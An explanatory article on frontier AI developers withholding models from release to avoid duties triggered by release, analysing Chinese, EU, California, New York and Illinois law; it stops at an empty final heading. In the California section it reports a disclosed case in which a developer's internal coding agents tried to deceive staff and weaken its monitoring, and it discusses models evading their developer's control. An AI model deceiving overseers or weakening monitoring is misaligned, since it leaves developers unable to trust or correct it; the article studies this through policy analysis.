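# Withholding frontier AI models from release to avoid regulation triggered by release

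## Rules that begin when a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and since 2023 China, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that affect this work. Many duties in these laws are release-triggered, meaning they begin when a developer makes a model available outside the company. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff, or shares it with a few chosen organisations, may therefore avoid a duty without breaking any law. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory avoidance, or regulatory arbitrage. How far developers can do this depends on what happens to a model before the public sees it.

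### From training to general release

Developers first train a frontier model on thousands of chips, which adjust its internal numbers over weeks or months until it handles text, code and images well. They then train it further by trial and error, with rewards for passing tests. Staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities and try to make it misbehave. If the results satisfy the company, it may move from testing to internal use, in which its own engineers and researchers use the model for real work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, place a system in this stage when it performs tasks and generates value only inside the organisation that made it. The developer may next offer partner access to a limited set of outside organisations it chooses, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos. With general release, the public or any paying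 customer can use the model.

Companies plan their safety work around similar stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). During internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended) and closely monitors their behaviour. Once a model is deployed outside the company, OpenAI has to guard against misuse and misalignment at scale.

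*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months as internal models before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, they note, it already had another model with gold-medal mathematics skills that the public would not get for months.

Developers can start using a model internally before its development has finished, and they can use it to help train its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later part of its development, and OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to monitor and debug the training run for new releases of Codex.

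Developers also keep using models internally after release. Charnock and colleagues therefore define an internally deployed model by its use, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and they include models that customers can also use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which covers only systems available exclusively to the organisation that developed them. They think it likely that a growing number of advanced systems will stay internal, possibly for their whole service life. The narrower definition is the useful one for studying avoidance, because a model on general sale has already triggered the duties that begin at release.

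Even then it can be hard to say what counts as the same model. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that staff can keep modifying an internal system without the version numbers and release dates that customers require. A company can also sell models derived from one it keeps. One researcher in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, expected developers to keep a large model and distil it (use it to train smaller, cheaper models) for their products. A company can also share a model's results without releasing the model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof, which anyone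 can read, after working with a version of Claude that the company had kept for research and that nobody outside can use.

A law that attaches duties to release has to specify which step counts as release. That step is an offer to the public in China, placing on the market or putting into service in the EU, and availability to a third party in California and New York.

### Why the law usually starts at the market

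A company that makes kettles can build and test any number of prototypes in its own workshop. Product-safety rules apply when it offers a kettle to customers. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps in AI law to three assumptions that lawmakers inherited from this kind of regulation: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

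These assumptions work well enough for most goods. A sale is easy to see, and it gives the regulator a seller, a date, a product to inspect and, later, complaints. Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny as sources of information about AI systems on the market. Most harm also occurs only after a product reaches customers, since there are many of them and the maker cannot supervise what they do. Rules that begin when a product goes on the market leave research alone, which matters to a government that wants an AI industry.

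Lawmakers have often begun regulating before any sale in industries where harm can occur that early. Kwon and Casper cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, and the Food and Drug Administration, which receives trial protocols from drug companies before testing begins. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, among others, and found that limits on internal access and use recur across them. Delaney and Acharya observe that a laboratory handling pathogens is regulated even if it markets nothing to the public.

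Frontier AI fits the kettle pattern badly in at least one respect, because its development and use clearly overlap. Whether the risk comes mainly from outside use is more debatable, and much of the case against release-triggered rules depends on the answer.

### A simple example from China

China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to providers that offer it to the public. Seven government bodies issued the rules that July, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 2, in the English text of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, research institutions and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology but have not provided such services to the mainland public. The official Chinese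 text, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), likewise excludes use (应用) as well as research and development. A developer could therefore let thousands of its own engineers use an unreleased frontier model without coming under these rules.

Officials made the exclusion explicit after public comment on an April 2023 draft. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), wrote in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the exclusion greatly reduced the compliance burden at the research stage and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally. The drafters therefore meant to exempt research and internal use.

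A developer that does serve the public is responsible as the producer of the content, must label generated images and video, and must stop illegal output and report it. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Some duties also cover how the model was developed before release. Article 7 requires the developer to use training data and base models from lawful sources, and under Article 19 inspectors can ask it to explain its training data and algorithms.

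By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing, and another 955 applications that use filed models had registered with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). A model that only its developer uses does not need to be on either list. The Measures define "technology", "provider" and "user" but not "the public", so their text does not settle whether a service for a few chosen partner firms would count as a service to the public.

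Some of the rules China has added since then have the same trigger. Its rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services offered to the public in China, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). Providers must assess safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

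The trial measures on AI ethics review, which ten Chinese government departments issued in spring 2026, apply whether or not anyone offers a service. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, they cover AI research and development within China that may pose ethical risks, for example to public order or to life and health. Organisations that do such work must set up an ethics committee. The project leader must apply to the committee with a technical plan, the data sources and a risk assessment, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. Experts convened by the authorities must then do a second review of some projects, including models that can influence public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety risks.

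A Chinese developer that withholds a model therefore avoids the 2023 duties but still has others. The first review is a fairly weak check, since the developer's own committee may carry it out. The second is harder to dismiss, and a capable general-purpose model could well be on the list. Article 26 of the ethics measures lets a project skip the expert review if a filing under the generative AI rules already covers ethical requirements. A developer that never files cannot use this exemption, so withholding could add a duty here.

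### The argument in five premises

The worry about release-triggered rules, as it applies to frontier models, runs as follows.

1. Important legal duties attach at release.
2. A developer can gain enough from a model without general release.
3. The duties cost enough to change the developer's decision.
4. Internal use of a frontier model carries serious risk.
5. Internal use is harder for outsiders to see than use by the public.

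The conclusion is that release-triggered rules push risk into less visible use.

Whether a law applies only once a model is released depends on its wording, and the Chinese example is clearer than most. Stix and colleagues read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" could, in most cases, cover more than public or commercial release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a book chapter, treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the California and New York laws expressly address internal use but leave key terms undefined.

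Of the twenty participants in the interview study who gave a clear view on models capable of doing AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants thought a company might speed up its own research by keeping such models internal. They also named pressures against doing so, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Twenty people's forecasts about one kind of model are weak evidence for a general claim, but they do show that people who know the field consider withholding a realistic option.

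The premise about cost holds only when the duties turn release from the better choice into the worse one. It can be false even though compliance may be expensive and secrecy may be profitable. The rule does not change the decision of a company that would have kept the model internal anyway to stay ahead of its rivals, or of one whose expected sales far exceed the cost of compliance.

The conclusion matters only if internal models are both risky and hidden. Kwon and Casper argue that they can be both, because they may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions without producing any of the signals that a product on the market does. Companies do not dispute that internal models need safety work. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

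People who make this argument may mean that the rules cause developers to withhold models they would otherwise have released (the strong version), or only that the rules don't cover withheld models, whatever the reason for withholding them (the weak version). Mills reports a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, because many employees doubt that the companies can release them safely. A release-triggered rule would not cover those models, even though the motive for withholding them is caution rather than avoiding regulation. Nor would it cover a model that a company withheld to deny its competitors a research tool, which is the incentive that Delaney and Acharya stress. Only the strong version therefore requires evidence about developers' reasons, because it depends on showing that the legal duties changed a decision.

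The two versions also call for different remedies. If the strong version is right, each duty that a legislature attaches to release leads developers to keep some more models internal, so the legislature has reason either to lighten those duties or to impose equivalent ones on internal use. If only the weak version is right, duties at release don't cause developers to withhold models. They only fail to cover models used internally, and the legislature can cover those without changing its existing rules.

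The strong version can apply in degrees, since a duty may delay a release by some months without preventing it, which lengthens the period when only the developer has the model. Withholding a model is also not always a failure of the law. If a developer keeps a model back because the law would require it to show that the model is safe for the public, and it cannot, the rule has worked for customers. Whether anyone else is safer depends on what the developer then does with the model.

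## Placing on the market and putting into service in EU law

The EU's AI Act covers a general-purpose model that a developer sells in the Union, and it very probably does not cover one that a developer uses only for research in California. The case is harder when a company's staff use a model in Dublin or Paris but its customers do not, because the text of the Act supports both answers.

The AI Act's definitions treat models and systems differently. A model is the trained network, and an AI system is that model plus the software, tools and permissions that let people use it. Article 3(9), in the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines placing on the market as first making a system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the system or model for distribution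 or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer (the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system) or "for own use in the Union". A company can therefore put a system into service for itself, but the definition does not mention models.

Article 2(1)(a), which sets the scope of the Act, has the same gap. It covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market.

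This matters because the duties written for frontier AI apply to models rather than systems. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the class of models with "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft. The rules for systems mostly deal with banned practices, high-risk uses, and transparency. An assistant that helps engineers write training code would rarely come under any of them.

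### Pistillo's arguments for coverage

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the fullest case for applying the Act to internal use. It identifies four ways the Act can apply, all of which start with the AI system.

The most direct way to put an unreleased system into service is through own use. A developer that gives its staff in the EU an internal assistant has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. The system must be used for its "intended purpose", but the provider decides that purpose, which can be internal work. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they have their offices, so being American does not exempt a developer.

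Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the Union, and the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority. Pistillo suggests that a foreign developer's engineers in Europe could qualify as deployers if they use a coding agent the company built overseas. Article 2(1)(c) extends to foreign providers and deployers when someone in the Union uses the system's output. Pistillo imagines a developer that runs an AI research system in its home country and sends the results to its European staff, who work with them.

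The boldest argument, which Pistillo rightly doubts, is that internal use is itself a way of placing something on the market. It relies on the fact that a commercial activity need not be a sale. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context", and a separate 2023 EU regulation includes use in a trader's own business. But the argument would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. If using a product in one's own business were enough to place it on the market, legislators would hardly have needed to write "own use" into the definition of putting into service.

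Only this last argument could apply directly to a model. The others show that the Act covers the system, and extending them to the model inside it takes a further step, which Pistillo finds in Recital 97.

### Recital 97 and the Commission's guidelines

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo argues that nearly all serious internal use fits this description, since a model can do little for a company without tools, computing power and access to its code. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover an internal system built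 on a weak, narrow model but not one built on a frontier model.

However, the next sentence in the numbered text of ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* says that the duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service it supplies to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exemption applies even if the provider has built the model into a system. Pistillo addresses the passage only in a footnote, although it is the strongest textual point against the memorandum's main argument.

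The recital then says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". If "always" includes internal use, frontier models lose the exemption and Pistillo's conclusion holds for the models that matter most. A developer's lawyer would reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, and that none apply to a model that has never reached the market. Because the sentence directly follows the exemption, it reads most naturally as a limit on it. But it is only a recital, and Article 2 still requires placing on the market.

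The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count some internal uses of a model, but not all, as placing it on the market. In eight of their nine examples of placing a model on the market, someone outside the company receives the model or a product that contains it. The ninth is a model that a company uses in "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or in internal processes that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission has thus turned the recital's exemption into a test for coverage. By implication, an internal process that meets neither condition is not covered. The example does not treat models with systemic risk separately.

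Pistillo cites this example to support the broad view of placing on the market, but quotes it without its two conditions. They weaken the point considerably, because the Commission would not have needed them if any business use were enough. The law firm Weil takes the opposite view. Its *Are you a GPAI model provider* answers "Generally, no", subject to the same two conditions, to the question of whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

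The word "essential" could still cover many internal uses of a model. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. A company in that position might struggle to provide its products if it lost the model that writes its code. But "essential for providing" a service more naturally describes a model that helps to run the service than one that helped to build it. The guidelines do not settle this, and they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

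### The exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider has developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A company that keeps a model for AI research might rely on this exemption. Pistillo argues that it is narrow, because research must be the only purpose both in development and in use. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is not exempt once the system is in service.

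The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims at developing a product or process and can extend to a pilot plant or full production. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate fault to study the fault would be scientific research, as would working out how a network arrives at its answers. Finding ways to get more computation out of a company's chips would be product-oriented research.

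Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection regulation counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. A new training method can also begin as general knowledge and become part of a product a year later. The exemption's wording is another problem. It applies to "AI systems or AI models", so a developer could build a system purely for research around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone. Even so, a company that uses its best model to help build the next one it will sell is developing a product in any ordinary sense, and Kwon and Casper agree that this use should not qualify for the exemption.

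Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on the model but not work with it, so the exclusion ends once staff start using the system for real tasks. An opponent can answer that the Act defines putting into service only for systems, so a model that never reaches the market stays in development indefinitely, however much staff use it. To rebut this, Pistillo has to rely again on Recital 97.

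The start of real use can also be hard to date if staff use a model widely during its development, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos. A developer could call that period testing, and a later inspector would have to work out from internal records what the staff were actually doing.

### Withheld versions of a released model

A developer that sells one version of a model and keeps a better one has a weaker claim to be outside the Act. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a huge body of data. Anything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. So a "helpful-only" version on the company's own servers and a stronger version that customers have not yet received would both be part of a model already on the market. The provider would have to keep assessing the risks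 of both.

The guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to distinguish one model from another. If a company sells a small model distilled from a large one it withholds, the two might therefore count as one model. This is less certain, because the small model may have had its own pre-training run. A developer would have to withhold everything that came from a given pre-training run to be reasonably confident of staying outside the Act.

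The duty to notify can arise even earlier. Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the 10²⁵ threshold or once it knows that the model will. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate, before the pre-training run starts, how much computation they will need. A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU may thus have to report it months before deciding whether to release it, and withholding the model later doesn't undo the notice.

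A developer that never meant to sell the model in the Union can argue that it is not a provider and has nothing to notify, because Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who both develops a model and places it on the market. The European Commission seems to share this view in its FAQ, which describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was supposed to clarify what providers must do during development. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, found no significant explanation of this in the final guidelines.

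### What the Code of Practice requires

Even if the Act does cover an internal model, its developer may have far fewer obligations than the developer of a released one. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that several developers have signed. Kwon and Casper compare two documents that the Code requires. The Safety and Security Framework describes at a high level how a company manages risk. The Model Report describes what a particular model can do and includes detailed evaluation results. Signatories must produce the Model Report only when they place a model on the market.

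Neither the framework nor the duty to report serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach, depends on a release. For a model used only internally, the Commission would therefore receive the company's general policy and reports of any serious incidents, but no test results.

This is hard to reconcile with the argument from Recital 97, which Kwon and Casper also accept. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due then too. The two positions are consistent only if the Code uses "placing on the market" in its everyday sense while the Act uses it in a wider one. A developer would be happy to accept that reading, but the Commission has little reason to, since it would bring internal models under the Act while exempting them from the Model Report, the most informative document.

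Signatories also agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by a standard they set themselves. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could describe its own offices as a lower-risk setting that needs fewer precautions. But as Pistillo points out, the Code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a signatory would have to test a covered internal model for that ability.

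A withheld model could also appear in the report on a released one. Pistillo cites a measure under which the Model Report must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the following six months, including with the help of other AI models. The Commission might learn from this that the company is using an unreleased model to help build its next product, though not necessarily how capable that model is.

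Some of the Act's other duties for models have little bearing on internal use. One is to give technical information to companies that build on the model, but no other companies build on an internal-only model. Another is to publish a summary of the training data, which the guidelines require for models placed on the market.

### Three cases

Suppose an American developer trains a frontier model in its own pre-training run and uses it only for AI research in the United States. It has not supplied the model on the Union market or put a system into service in the Union. If it sends research results to colleagues in Europe, Pistillo's argument from output might bring the system under the Act, but Article 2(1)(c) does not mention general-purpose models. The Commission could argue that the research is essential for providing the company's later products in Europe, but that would be a very broad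 reading of the guidelines, and the developer would probably win. The Act would still apply to the later products themselves.

If the company gives the same model to its engineers in Paris, it has put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and it is probably a deployer there too. The Act covers the system unless the research exemption applies, though coverage alone brings few duties. Whether the Act also covers the model depends on which part of Recital 97 prevails. The sentences on integration and systemic risk favour coverage, while the exemption for purely internal processes weighs against it, and the guidelines also lean against it. A cautious company could avoid this question by blocking access from its European offices. There would still be doubt about the results it sends them, and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

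The answer is clearer if an unreleased model runs part of a service that the company sells in the EU. Elon Musk has written that his company xAI's model, Grok, will read every post and watch every video on the social network X, more than 100 million a day, to choose what users see. If a company did this with a model it had never offered to customers, European users would depend on the model every time they opened the app. That fits the Commission's ninth example well, and the duties for models would apply. For a more marginal use, such as drafting replies for support staff to check, the developer could still dispute whether the model was "essential". A model used to decide whose account to close is easier to classify, since it may affect people's rights whether or not it is essential.

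EU duties on their own give a developer a reason to skip or delay a European release, but only a weak reason to withhold a model from everyone. A company can avoid the Act by selling its model everywhere except in Europe, and Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. A company that does this loses only its European sales, whereas one that keeps the model internal loses all of them.

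### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate or, as its guidelines state, one that fails to notify it of a model with systemic risk.

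The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the market does not threaten a company that has never offered the model for sale. Its other powers could matter more, but they apply to providers, so a developer could contest a request for information by arguing that it is not the model's provider. The Commission would also need a reason to make the request, and it may not have one if only the company's own staff have used the model.

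EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 without settling the question. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July and mainly gives companies more time to meet the duties for high-risk systems. It does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to Article 2(1)(a), the two research exemptions or the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service. This is weak evidence that legislators accept the gap, because the amendment was meant to simplify the Act and was not about internal use.

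The 2025 guidelines therefore remain the main official statement on internal use, and no fine or court ruling on it is publicly known. The European Commission has said it will review the guidelines as technology and the market change. In such a review, it could state without new legislation that the exemption for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that disagreed could take the question to the Court of Justice.

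## Deploying to a third party in US law

California's law deals with internal use directly, unlike the EU's AI Act. It requires a developer to publish a report on a frontier model only when the developer makes the model available to someone else. Large developers also have duties for models they keep to themselves, but they carry out most of these duties in private and by standards they write themselves. New York and Illinois have followed California closely, with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the main federal arrangements of 2026 are voluntary.

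### Who California's law covers

The California law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. SB 53 can therefore apply to a company months before it has anything to release, and continues to apply if it never releases the model.

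Most of the duties on internal use fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that sells its older models and withholds the newest could easily exceed this threshold, but a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing would not, however capable its model. Such a laboratory would avoid both the public report and most of the internal duties by withholding all its models. It would still have to report serious incidents, and it could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

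### What counts as deploying

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". One outside company is enough, and the definition does not mention payment. Offering a model to a few chosen partners is therefore clearly deployment in California, whereas China's 2023 rules leave open whether this counts as a service to the public.

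Under the definition's one exception, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. Without this exception, a company that sent a model to outside testers would have to publish its report before it had their results. But the primary purpose can be disputed. If a partner tests a model for a month and also does useful work with it, the developer can describe it all as evaluation, and an official who doubted this would need to know what the partner mostly used the model for.

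SB 53 does not define "third party". It defines "affiliate" but uses the term only to add up revenue, so it is unclear whether a developer deploys a model by sharing it with a sister company. Separate companies are usually separate persons in law, which is a reason to treat the sister company as a third party. A corporate group could argue that the model never left the business.

Sharing only a model's results, such as a proof or a piece of software, is easier to classify because the model stays inside the company. A withheld model that runs behind a service, such as the social network feed that the European Commission's guidelines probably cover, is harder to classify. In California, the developer could argue that its customers receive a feed of posts, not a model they can use. The Californian trigger may therefore be narrower than the European one for such services, though it may be wider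 than the Chinese one for partner access.

### The public report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its own safety framework. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

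The state does not approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait after publishing it. SB 53 sets no test that a model must pass before release. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. A developer that already writes a detailed system card therefore has only modest extra work at release. When the developer withholds a model, the public loses more than the developer saves, because the developer no longer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

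### Duties for models that stay inside

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that applies to all its frontier models, released or not. The framework has to describe how the company handles ten subjects, and three of them clearly concern unreleased models:

- keeping the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) safe from theft or tampering;
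- reviewing risk assessments and safeguards as part of a decision to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally";
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

SB 53 lets the developer decide what level of risk is too high and which safeguards are adequate. But the developer must follow its framework, so a company that promises a particular check before internal use and then skips it has broken the law.

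The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. The office must restrict access to the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The law does not prescribe how detailed they must be. Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a developer that did none in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise. It could not skip assessments for long without departing from its framework, which must explain how it assesses internal use.

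The definition of catastrophic risk limits what these assessments have to cover. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, so it applies even if the model never leaves the company. But it does not list the automation of AI research, which the EU's Code of Practice treats as a source of systemic risk. A Californian developer that uses a withheld model to build its successor must consider whether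 the model could escape control, but does not have to assess the faster pace of research as a risk in itself.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. In the fourth, a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

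This last condition could matter in a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. Its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring during internal coding work, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The behaviour fits the first part of the definition well. Whether it counts as a critical safety incident depends on how much it raised the risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first.

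### Why "extensively" matters

SB 53 does not define "extensively", so a developer has to decide when internal use is extensive enough to require a review. It could judge this by the number of staff who use a model, the computing power they use to run it, the share of the company's work it does, or the permissions it has.

Suppose a company gives 5,000 employees a chat assistant built on a new model. It also lets 20 researchers run thousands of copies of the model that write code and start training experiments. The assistant has far more users, but the research agents may use more computing power and are better placed to get around oversight. A framework that measured extensive use only by the number of users would let the company begin the riskier work without the review that extensive use requires.

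The start of extensive use can be as hard to date as the end of testing in EU law. SB 53 ties the review to a decision to use the model extensively. If each team starts using the model when it finds a reason to, and nobody ever makes that decision, the company can argue that the review was never due.

A developer would still have its other duties under a narrow reading of "extensively". The clause on managing risk and the duty to send summaries refer to "internal use" without qualification, so they apply to light use as well. The lack of a definition of "extensively" mostly affects when the first review happens.

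A developer also has to publish its framework, so readers can see whether it has defined "extensively" narrowly or not at all. If it later makes a material modification to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so a company that quietly redefined "extensively" could argue that the change was not material.

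California is unlikely to settle the meaning of "deployment" or "extensive use" soon. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but its recommendations need not cover those two terms. The legislature or a court could still clarify them.

### New York and Illinois

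Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced much of the Act with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The original version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, but the final version uses California's test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

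New York's reporting requirement is likewise triggered when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and the act also addresses internal use. A developer that withholds a model to avoid California's report would therefore avoid New York's too. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act tracks SB 53 closely but adds provisions on incidents, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

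New York may also be able to clarify its law more easily than California. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department might be able to define significant internal use without a new statute. SB 53 gives California's emergency office rule-making power concerning federal standards for incident reports, which the office could not use to clarify "extensively".

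Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act substantially follows the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. MeriTalk reports that developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report's required contents are nearly the same as in California.

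Illinois also requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as a significant step beyond California and New York in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must also assess the company's internal controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

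The audit depends on the developer's size, not on a release, so a company cannot avoid it by withholding one model. An auditor checking whether the company follows its framework would have good reason to look at the internal models it covers. The maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for a company of this size. The audit report may be a stronger incentive to comply, because it would record any failure.

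### The proposed ban on deployment

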